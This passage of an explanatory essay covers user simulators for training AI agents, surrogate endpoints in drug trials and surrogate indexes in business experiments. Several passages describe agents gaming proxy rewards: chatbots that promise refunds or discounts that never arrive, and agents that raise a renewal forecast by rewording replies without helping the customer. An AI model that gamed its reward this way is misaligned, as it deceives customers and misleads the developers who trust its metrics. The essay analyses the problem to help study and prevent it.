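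The simulators also rated the agent generously. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated it much higher for how human it seemed and how willing a customer would be to use it again, though slightly lower for completing the task. Telling a simulator how simulators differ from people didn't make it more like them. When Zhou and colleagues wrote new instructions for GPT-5 mini based on their findings, its similarity to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

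Phan and colleagues report a larger gap for newer models, with a GPT-5.5 agent succeeding 82–84% of the time when leading models played the customer and 63.6% of the time with people. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% for a GPT-5.2 agent with people. If the figure comes from their study, part of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a stronger agent than GPT-5.2.

In both roles, people in these tests followed written instructions. A customer who has really lost money may behave differently again.

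Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, isolated the effect of incomplete information by hiding each sentence of a cooperative simulator's messages from the agent with a probability of 0.4. The simulator received no information about which sentences were hidden. An agent with 4 billion parameters, trained on complete messages, solved 53.9% of shop tasks when it received complete messages and 41.2% when sentences were hidden.

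Training the agent on messages with the same gaps didn't help. It solved 39.2% of the tasks with incomplete messages. In a separate set of booking tasks, the researchers warned agents that messages might be incomplete. The agents asked for information five times as often after a gap, but their success rates hardly changed.

Bao and colleagues had more success by assigning credit to individual turns. Before each action, the agent wrote down what the task required, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. Training then compared turns from different rollouts that had reached the same situation. A 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way with incomplete messages solved 76.8% of the booking tasks, compared with 72.0% after ordinary group-relative training. Three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so this difference alone is weak evidence, but the method also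 beat ordinary training in the other 11 comparisons. All 12 comparisons involved simulated users.

### Training with simulators and testing with people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training with a simulator helps real users. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. The simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model, either prompted to play a user or fine-tuned on WildChat. Two outside judges scored each conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward. The judges knew the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out.

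Afterwards, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn for at least five turns. The researchers also had a different group of language models judge the assistants on WildBench, a set of real requests with a checklist for each. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100 in simulated conversations, followed by how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

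| Simulator used in training | Score with role-played user | Score with fine-tuned user | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Role-played | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-played, with a persona | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

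Training with the basic role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only about half the time. The smaller gain of 12 points with the fine-tuned user would have been some warning of this. Testing an agent with a simulator it hasn't trained with is therefore an easy check to run before recruiting people.

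Using a larger model to simulate the user significantly improved the assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when the user was role-played. A fine-tuned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because both draw on WildChat, although the benchmark's requests come from conversations the simulator hadn't seen. The human study doesn't have that problem, but it covered only writing tasks. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for mathematics or coding.

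Training with MIMESIS as the simulated user also produced better agents than training with a prompted model, but only in tests with other simulators. The reward came from the tasks, so the simulator was needed to provide realistic conversations. Phan and colleagues tested the agents in eight environments with nine simulators that neither agent had encountered. The average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS.

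They raised it to 31.1 by also using the simulated user's private thoughts. After each conversation, a coaching model read those thoughts and the simulated user's next message, then wrote a note on how the agent could have improved its reply. Training gave extra weight to words that the agent would have been more likely to write if it had seen the note. Once trained, the agent works without the notes or the simulated user's thoughts.

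### Using the simulated user's rating

A dissatisfied user may rephrase a request without complaining, so an outside judge can miss the dissatisfaction. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the user simulator privately assesses each reply before writing its next message. The assessment includes a rating from 1 to 5, which can serve directly as the reward.

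WildChat contains no such ratings, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from the conversations. They then tested the simulators on 909 human-rated conversations from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). The simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38–0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24–0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. Dou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7 for simulators given profiles of each user's background and writing style, although their test may not be directly comparable.

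Naous and colleagues used the same simulator to train a small assistant on either an outside judge's scores or the simulated user's ratings. Before training, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on WildBench's checklists. It met 41.1% after training on the judge's scores and 41.4% after training on the simulated user's ratings, a difference well within the noise. Using the simulated user's ratings took less than half as much computing because there was no separate judge to run.

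Gemini 3.1 Pro scored these assistants, and no people tested them. Gemini had also written the assessments used to train the simulator, so the assistants may have scored higher because their training favored what that model rates highly. Even ratings from an ordinary prompted simulator raised the score to 40.5%, so the benchmark did little to distinguish good sources of reward from mediocre ones.

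The researchers told Gemini to consider only faults that a user could notice. This makes the assessments more realistic, but it also lets a false answer earn a high rating. A customer who reads that her refund is on its way has no reason to complain yet, even if the agent never issued it.

### Looking beyond the next reply

One way to make a reward less short-sighted is to simulate what happens next. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) does this within the conversation. It samples several ways the conversation could continue after a reply, with a simulated user writing the user's messages, then calculates

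reward of a reply = average score of the simulated continuations.

This is the Monte Carlo method used to score steps in mathematics, except that a simulated person takes part in each continuation. Suppose the support agent asks whether both charges were for the same account. The question may look less helpful than a refund if it is judged immediately. If the continuations show that the customer has two accounts and that both charges were correct, the question receives a higher reward.

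People also tested CollabLLM, and they were more satisfied and finished their work faster than with the original model. CollabLLM's simulator was a role-played user, so the poor result for role-played users in the study by Suh and colleagues doesn't apply to every training method.

A simulated conversation ends before many consequences appear. Suppose one draft promises the customer a refund by tomorrow, while another correctly tells her it will take ten days. A simulated customer who rates them straight away might give the false promise 5 and the honest answer 3. If she rates them a week later, with no money in her account, she might give the false promise 1 and the honest answer 4. Training on the immediate ratings would teach the agent to make false promises.

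The shopping chatbots in *RLHS* went wrong in this way. To address this, Liang and colleagues simulated the purchase and showed the rater what the shopper had received before asking for a rating. In a later study with people, chatbots trained this way served shoppers better than those trained on immediate ratings.

The method depends on simulating the consequences correctly. In the shop, the product data show whether a television has the 8K resolution the chatbot claimed. If a language model simulated the consequences from the agent's reply alone, it might predict that the refund arrives tomorrow, and the false promise would still get a 5. The support company can take refund times from its payment records, but it has no record yet of what a new customer will do on day 90.

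### Averages and individual customers

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who contact merchants through a mobile app, in industries such as healthcare and cars. The simulator also determines whether each customer *converts*, which means leaving contact details. TRACER doesn't model the merchant's revenue, so a conversion doesn't show whether a sale would follow.

Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the customer's interest at every turn of 8,040 real conversations. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write the customer's messages and predict these scores. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the same final score as the real customer and for getting there in a similar way.

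To compare two conversations, they used *dynamic time warping*, which matches sequences that follow the same course at different speeds. If the real customer's scores were 2, 2, 3 and 5 and the simulated customer's were 2, 3 and 5, the method matches the single 2 to both of the real ones, and the mismatch is zero. The reward for the course of the conversation is then

η × exp[−α(D + β × difference in length) / T],

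where D is the total mismatch between matched scores and T is the length of the real conversation. The constants α and β set the penalties, and η lowers the reward for simulated customers whose interest hardly changes.

The researchers tested TRACER on 3,866 other conversations from 762 groups of similar customers who had contacted the same merchant. The table compares the simulators on overall conversion rate, average error in each group's conversion rate, and the share of individual outcomes they predicted correctly.

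| Customer | Conversion rate | Average error per group | Individual outcomes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 51.2% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 5.8% | 47.3 points | 50.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, prompted | 79.7% | 42.5 points | 58.4% |
| TRACER without reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 39.8 points | 57.6% |
| TRACER | 50.5% | 16.5 points | 79.2% |

TRACER's overall conversion rate was within one percentage point of the real one, although it was wrong about one customer in five, because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. A simulator that tossed a coin for each customer would come almost as close to the real rate while getting only half the individual outcomes right. The groups contain about five conversations each, so some of the error in their rates is due to chance.

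Without reinforcement learning, the simulated customers sounded fairly human but converted far too rarely. Annotators shown one of these simulated conversations alongside a real one picked out the real one 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the full version, annotators did no better than guessing.

A simulator used to train an agent must also predict how different replies would affect the same customer. Real conversations can't test this directly, because each customer received only one reply at each point. Chen and colleagues asked annotators in 449 cases whether a customer's interest should rise, fall or stay the same. TRACER agreed with the majority on 81.0% of the rises, 88.7% of the falls and 74.2% of the cases with no change. These figures measure agreement with people's expectations of customers, which may differ from what customers do.

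People also played customers in conversations with seven assistants. Ranking the assistants by how many of these customers converted gave nearly the same order as ranking them with TRACER (correlation 0.955). This is encouraging for choosing between assistants, but training an assistant may require much finer distinctions between its own replies.

Whether the reward comes from an outside judge or a simulated customer's decision could affect such training. When a language model scored the seven assistants for qualities such as accuracy and empathy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B converted more of TRACER's customers. The correlation between quality and conversion was 0.57, but with only seven assistants, this estimate is too uncertain to show that the two are related.

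Chen and colleagues leave training an agent with TRACER to future work. Conversion happens during the conversation, so an agent rewarded for it could increase its reward by promising something the merchant can't deliver. TRACER also trained with a single assistant that followed a standard sales procedure, so it may have had little chance to learn how customers respond to an invented discount.

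## Surrogate endpoints in drug approval

A simulator or predictor trained on past customers may be wrong about how customers will respond to something new. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. To learn whether a drug prolongs life, they may have to follow thousands of patients for years. Many trials therefore measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a substitute that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

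The history of surrogate endpoints in medicine is useful here because researchers have often gone on to measure the real outcome in randomised trials. These trials assign the drug at random, so in a large trial the groups start out alike and a clear difference in deaths can be attributed to the drug.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that suppressing these beats seemed sure to help because they reduce blood flow and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes. Statistics supported this expectation, since patients with these arrhythmias had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points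 in Clinical Trials*).

Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. No trial had shown that they prevented deaths, but more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Many people were so confident of the benefit that they thought giving patients a placebo was unethical, as Fleming recalls in *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process* (2005).

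There were some grounds for doubt. Beta-blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they affect the body in many ways besides suppressing arrhythmia. Trials of other drugs against arrhythmia had found no significant benefit, though most were small. A 500-patient pilot study that ended in 1986 was also too small to measure an effect on deaths. The US National Institutes of Health began the full trial in 1987. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reproduces the trial's official record.

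The patients had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly and adjusted the dose. Only patients whose extra beats responded to treatment entered the main comparison, so the surrogate predicted a benefit for everyone in it. The researchers then randomly assigned each of these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

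The investigators stopped treatment with encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. The table gives the final count of deaths, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
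| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and the largest increase was in deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in both groups, so these less serious events did not predict the extra deaths, which the researchers could not explain. The researchers continued comparing moricizine with a placebo until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths.

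The result applies to people who have had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial didn't include.

### A correct correlation and a wrong decision

An invented example shows how a drug can improve a good predictor of survival and still kill people. Suppose 4% of patients whose extra beats are suppressed die within a year, compared with 8% of the others. Without treatment, the beats are suppressed in half the patients, so the death rate is

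0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 6%.

A drug raises the share with suppressed beats to 90%. The predicted death rate is then

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 8% = 4.4%.

But the drug also harms the heart directly, which adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. The real death rate is 8.4%, so the drug kills more people than it saves. Any direct harm above 1.6 points would have outweighed the benefit.

The decision was wrong even though the correlation held. Even among patients who take the drug, those with suppressed beats have a death rate of 8%, compared with 12% for the rest, so a researcher who looked only at treated patients would find that the surrogate still ranked them correctly.

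In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard than correlation. He defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of whether the treatment changes it is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the outcome. Fleming gives two conditions that together guarantee this:

- The surrogate is correlated with the outcome.
- The surrogate captures the whole net effect of the treatment on the outcome.

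*Informed decision‐making* writes Prentice's criteria as formulas for the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, they amount to

P(outcome | surrogate) ≠ P(outcome)

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The second line means that once we know the value of a patient's surrogate, also knowing whether she took the drug doesn't help us predict her outcome. The invented example meets the first condition but not the second, because a patient with suppressed beats has a 4% risk of death without the drug and 8% with it.

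The second condition is also hard to check, because researchers have to count deaths among people taking the drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that one trial is often too small to show whether the condition holds. The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) calls the criteria too rigid, because a surrogate rarely accounts for a drug's entire effect.

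### Four ways a surrogate fails

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can mislead. The medical examples below come from their review and Fleming's later article. The last column gives invented equivalents for the support agent.

| Why the surrogate fails | Medical example | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't on the causal path to the outcome | Pregnant women with HIV who have few CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) pass on the virus more often, but raising the cell count wouldn't be expected to prevent this | Satisfied customers often write "thank you", but asking for thanks doesn't make them satisfied |
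| The treatment affects only one of several paths | An antibiotic in the nose left 4.6% of surgical patients carrying a bacterium there, compared with 21.3% on placebo, but wound infections were about equally common (2.3% and 2.4%) | Quicker replies improve the conversation, but the customer leaves because of the price |
| The treatment works by a path the surrogate misses | Interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70% in children with an immune disorder, with no detectable change in two laboratory measures | The agent fixes a fault that would have caused another double charge next month, but the conversation looks no better |
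| The treatment has separate effects of its own | Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats but increased deaths | The agent promises a discount that the company won't give |

The third failure makes a good treatment look useless. Researchers testing interferon gamma first planned a trial so short that it could measure only the laboratory results, and it would have missed the benefit. Combining several early measurements, as economists do with a *surrogate index*, partly remedies the second failure.

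Fleming and DeMets think the fourth failure, in which the drug has separate effects, is usually the most likely explanation, though they say they can only speculate about individual drugs. These effects are hard to anticipate because they are unrelated to the reason for giving the drug.

A treatment can also change what a measurement predicts. In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. Yet the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that fluoride had also made the bones more brittle.

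### The same surrogate with different drugs

A surrogate can be reliable for one treatment and misleading for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial of simvastatin, cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths fell by 30%.

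The drug torcetrapib failed in the 2000s. It improved cholesterol levels by blocking a protein called CETP, but patients who took it died at a higher rate. A National Academies history of surrogate endpoints lists a 2008 discussion of whether the failure was also evidence against other drugs that block CETP.

Cancer trials often use *progression-free survival*, the time until the tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab, with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, for one kind of advanced breast cancer because it extended this time by 5.9 months. Later trials found more toxic effects and no improvement in survival or quality of life, and the approval ended in 2011, as Kemp and Prasad (2017) recount in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*. The later trials also did not reproduce the size of the original delay, according to *An urgent call to raise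 the bar in oncology*, so the first trial probably overstated the drug's effect even on the surrogate. In advanced colorectal cancer, however, progression-free survival predicts overall survival well.

HIV researchers have used both a poor surrogate and a good one. They first relied on the poor one, the number of CD4 cells, which falls as the disease advances. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 large trials and found that the cell count improved significantly in seven of the eight where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it didn't. The cell count therefore correctly indicated whether treatment worked in nine of the 16 trials, little better than chance.

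*Viral load*, the amount of virus in the blood, has been a much better surrogate. The virus causes the disease, and the loss of CD4 cells is one of its effects. Waiting for illness or death would take many years, so trials of HIV drugs now usually test whether viral load falls below a set level. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* (2026) lists viral load suppression as an accepted surrogate.

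Even viral load could serve as a surrogate endpoint only under certain conditions. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets warned that new drugs reduced it only briefly. By 2005 Fleming considered a fall to undetectable levels for six months reasonably likely, rather than proven, to predict a benefit in patients with advanced infection.

### Validation across many trials

One trial can rarely establish Prentice's second condition, so researchers now compare many trials. For each randomised trial, they calculate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome. They then plot each trial as a point on a graph and check whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome.

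Suppose the invented example includes three other drugs that suppress extra beats in an additional 10%, 20% and 40% of patients and have no other effects. They lower the death rate by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points, so a plot of the change in death rate against suppression is a straight line. The harmful drug also suppresses extra beats in an additional 40% of patients, but it raises the death rate by 2.4 percentage points, which puts it far from the line. If researchers had tested only the first three drugs, the surrogate would have seemed to predict deaths perfectly.

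The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate explain. Kemp and Prasad describe the guidelines of Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments. The institute considers a surrogate valid only if the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation R is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper bound is at most 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of 0.49, so effects on the surrogate explain just under half of the variation.

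One surrogate that passes is *disease-free survival* after surgery for colon cancer, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Across 15 trials, treatment effects on three-year disease-free survival predicted effects on five-year overall survival (R² = 0.9). All the trials tested treatments based on one drug, 5-fluorouracil, so Fleming argues that the result validates the surrogate for that class of treatment in colon cancer, but not for every cancer drug.

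He illustrates the limit with two ways to reduce HIV transmission from mothers to their babies, a short course of antiviral drugs and feeding with formula instead of breast milk. But where the water is unsafe, formula can cause fatal infections, so the fall in transmission from formula feeding would greatly overstate the number of babies saved.

### What later trials of cancer drugs found

Regulators have often used surrogates without this kind of support. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* (Chen, Haslam and Prasad, 2020) counted 194 approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. In 64 of them, the FDA accepted a surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. The study found no documented correlation with survival for 39 of the 64, and a consistently high correlation for only three.

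Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad's *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (2024) covers 392 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to January 2023, 78% of which rested on surrogates. Researchers later tested 147 of the surrogate-based approvals for an effect on survival and found a benefit in 38 (26%).

Some of the other 109 may still have helped patients. A trial can be too small to detect a real benefit, and treatments that patients take afterwards can hide one. A drug may also relieve symptoms without prolonging life, although Kemp and Prasad report that only one of 18 cancer drugs that had failed to prolong survival had clearly improved quality of life. Elbaz and colleagues were also generous in counting a drug as successful if any one trial found a survival benefit.

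Prasad, a critic of the practice, is an author of all these counts, but other work also finds that a survival benefit is far from assured. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) examined 102 trials meant to confirm early approvals. Survival improved significantly in a third of them, and quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 that reported it.

### Early approval and later confirmation

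One argument for surrogate endpoints is that some patients can't wait for longer trials. The FDA created *accelerated approval* in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for serious diseases without adequate treatments. The FDA can approve a drug if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. One success was imatinib, which greatly improved the prospects of people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Shorter trials also cost less, so companies can test more drugs.

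Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They estimated that early access gave these patients 76,000 extra years of life and cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and more than half the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. Approving drugs on surrogate endpoints can therefore add many years of life in total even when most of the approvals add none.

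Approval based on a surrogate endpoint also depends on later trials to confirm that the drug benefits patients. In 2003 the FDA reviewed eight cancer products that still lacked this confirmation, and their trials were due to finish an average of ten years after approval. Patients had little reason to join a trial once they could get the drug without one, and one trial recruited eight patients a year. The companies also felt much less urgency once their drugs were approved.

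More recent figures are better but mixed. In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022), Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, who work for the drug company Amgen, call the programme largely successful because half the approvals had become regular ones, in a median of 3.2 years. However, regular approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer or feel better. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes 46 approvals granted at least five years earlier. The FDA had made 63% of them regular, although only 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit. Companies had withdrawn another 22%.

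The evidence used to confirm an early approval is sometimes another surrogate. In the same study, 44% of conversions to regular approval were based on progression-free survival and 40% on overall survival. A drug can therefore receive early approval for shrinking tumours and regular approval for delaying their growth, without evidence that it helps patients live longer.

The rules have become stricter in some respects. Congress has given the FDA more authority over accelerated approvals and a faster way to withdraw them (Medical Xpress, 2024). Under a 2016 law, companies and researchers can also ask the FDA to qualify a surrogate for use with many drugs. Qualification requires evidence from several randomised trials. The FDA qualified bone density for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, after more than 12 years of work on mostly existing data. Older surrogates don't have to meet this requirement,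 and a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer, cited by Institute for Progress, found no published analysis across trials for 22 of them.

### From drugs to agents

For the support agent, Prentice's second condition becomes

P(customer stays | forecast, new policy) = P(customer stays | forecast, old policy).

The earlier example of warm replies that mention a refund violates this condition, because the new agent sent the same replies but issued fewer refunds. The predictor had learned accurately from past work, but training changed how the agent got high forecasts. If training had instead taught the agent to issue more of the refunds customers were owed, the forecast might have stayed correct.

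The developer can't learn which of these will happen from more old conversations, just as researchers couldn't have learned what encainide would do from more records of untreated patients. It also isn't enough for the forecast to discriminate well on the new agent's conversations. In the invented drug example, patients whose beats were suppressed still did better than those whose beats weren't, even though the drug raised the death rate in both groups. The developer needs to know whether the behaviour that raises the forecast also raises renewals.

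The analogy understates the risk in one respect, because regulators assess drugs one at a time while training searches over many behaviours. Suppose one drug in 20 has a harm that its surrogate misses. A regulator who assesses one drug has a 5% chance of encountering such a harm. If an agent tries 100 behaviours, each with an independent 5% chance of a harm that the forecast misses, the chance that at least one has such a harm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If that behaviour also gets a higher forecast, training will make it more common.

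A support agent writes the text that the predictor reads, so it can also raise the forecast by changing a sentence, without doing anything more for the customer. Encainide had no such shortcut, because it could change the reading on a heart monitor only by changing the patient's heartbeat.

In other respects, the company is better placed than a drug regulator. It can randomly assign customers to the old or the new agent without risking anyone's life, and it can read every reply. If renewals fall, it can restore the old agent the same day, whereas bevacizumab kept its approval for breast cancer for three years.

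## Predicted business results

A company can randomly assign customers to its old or new support agent, but it must still wait 90 days to compare renewals. Economists and technology companies shorten such waits by predicting long-run results from what people do in the first days or weeks. Several later checked their predictions against the real results.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one forecast. A researcher first fits the forecast to past data that contain both the early measurements and the long-run outcome:

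index = average outcome of past people with the same early measurements and background.

The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in a new experiment and compares the groups:

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it.

Suppose that 14 days after each conversation, the support company checks whether the customer still uses the product and whether she has reopened her ticket.

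| Behaviour in the first 14 days | Stayed to day 90, past records | Share of old agent's customers | Share of new agent's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the product, ticket stays closed | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Uses the product, reopens the ticket | 70% | 20% | 15% |
| Stops using the product | 40% | 30% | 25% |

The index averages 0.71 for the old agent and 0.745 for the new one. The company therefore estimates that the new agent raises renewals by 3.5 percentage points. It gets this estimate 76 days before the real figure is available.

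The estimate needs two assumptions besides random assignment. *Surrogacy*, which is Prentice's second condition applied to all the early measurements together, means that customers with the same early behaviour and background are equally likely to stay whichever agent they had. *Comparability* means that customers with the same early behaviour and background are as likely to stay now as they were in the past records.

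Suppose the new agent promises a discount on the third monthly bill, but customers never receive it. They behave well for 14 days, but only 80% of those in the top row stay to day 90. The new agent's renewal rate is then 68.5%, a drop of 2.5 points instead of the 3.5-point gain the index predicted.

A failure of comparability may do less damage. If a rival has cut its prices since the old records were made, every rate in the table might fall by 10 points. Both averages would then fall by 10 points, and the difference between them would still be 3.5 points. If only the top row's rate fell, from 90% to 70%, the difference would shrink to 1.5 points.

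As with a drug, the company can't check surrogacy until it has late results for the new agent.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had tracked people for nine years. They set aside the long-run results from one location, Riverside, and learned the index from three others. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to estimate the nine-year effect on employment closely. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the real nine-year results, because the index leaves out later variation unrelated to the early measurements.

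The index depends on what the customer did after the reply, so an agent's wording can raise it only by changing the customer's behaviour. This is an advantage over a renewal predictor that reads only the conversation. But the company has to wait 14 days for the index and gets it only for the reply it sent, not for the other drafts.

### Early decisions compared with later results

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked the method on 200 randomised experiments at Netflix. The experiments covered 1,098 variants of the algorithms that personalise what members see. The researchers predicted the average daily value of an outcome over 63 days from its values on the first 14:

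predicted average = β₀ + β₁ × (value on day 1) + … + β₁₄ × (value on day 14).

They learned the weights β either from the same members' behaviour before the experiment or from a similar experiment. They then assumed that Netflix would launch every variant that brought a statistically significant improvement, and checked whether it would have made the same decision with the prediction as with the full 63 days.

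Launch decisions based on the index matched those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the variants that would have been launched using the index, 79% also passed on the 63-day results, and none proved significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the variants that passed on the 63-day results.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks. Together, the three percentages imply that only about one variant in ten passed on the 63-day results, so launching nothing would have matched about 90% of the decisions. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes it easier to predict than whether someone will still subscribe on day 90.

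Shorter experiments may still be worthwhile for Netflix even if they miss a third of the good variants. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to achieve the same total gain, while cutting experiments from two months to two weeks would make room for up to four times as many.

Data from the delivery company DoorDash are less favourable to the method. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue from 196 of its experiments that both assumptions fail in practice. One reason is that a product change usually stays in place after the early measurements and continues to affect people. A new support agent would also continue to affect customers, because someone who writes again on day 40 would deal with it again.

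Their alternative treats each past experiment, rather than each customer, as one data point, as medical researchers do when they compare effects across trials. It picks the past experiments whose early effects most resemble those of the new one, then fits a line that predicts the effect on day 55 from the effects in the first 20 days. In their tests, this did better than versions of the surrogate index that used the same summary data. However, the method needs many completed long experiments, which a company that has replaced its support agent three times doesn't have.

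### Learning whom to offer a discount

Netflix would use its predictions to accept or reject changes that people had designed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) came closer to training an agent. They used predicted revenue to learn a policy for choosing which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount.

The first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers. The newspaper cut the price for 806 of them, chosen partly at random, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers predicted each subscriber's 18-month revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, and learned a policy from these predictions. They learned other policies from early revenue alone and from actual 18-month revenue. They then used the actual revenue to estimate how much each policy would have earned.

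The policy learned from predicted revenue did significantly better than giving no discounts, but the policies learned from revenue in the first one to six months did not. A discount costs money immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays longer, so early revenue alone is a poor measure of the discount's value.

The policy learned from predictions earned $8 less per subscriber than the one learned from real revenue, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Yang and colleagues conclude that they can rule out large losses, but the interval is wide. For comparison, they predicted that a similar policy would earn $40 more per subscriber over three years than giving no discounts. The two 18-month policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, so the comparison depends on the other 28%.

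The researchers also estimated the gain from their approach at $4–5 million over three years, across this experiment and a second one. That figure is a projection from the index, not money the newspaper had already received.

When the early period was only one month long, the index gave a wrong estimate of the discount's effect, and the policy learned from the index wasn't significantly better than giving no discounts. The discount lasted eight weeks, so after one month nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

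Choosing between two actions requires less accuracy than estimating an effect, because the policy only needs to know which action is better for each type of subscriber. Suppose the discount really earns $30 from one type and the index predicts $10. The policy still offers the discount and loses nothing. If the discount really costs $5 and the index predicts a gain of $2, the policy loses $5 on each such subscriber. In general,

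loss = average of (true value of the best action − true value of the chosen action).

This tolerance helps less when training searches over every reply a language model could write than when it searches over a few reasonable offers that people chose in advance.

Yang and colleagues describe how an action can make the index inaccurate. Suppose only dedicated subscribers have read one section of the newspaper, so reading it predicts a long subscription. An offer that draws casual readers to the section raises their predicted revenue without making them dedicated.

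### Where companies found predictions unreliable

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who met for a one-day workshop. They largely agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm in the long run. But the public evidence for this is thin, because few companies run long experiments, and companies tend to stop experiments that show very large early effects.

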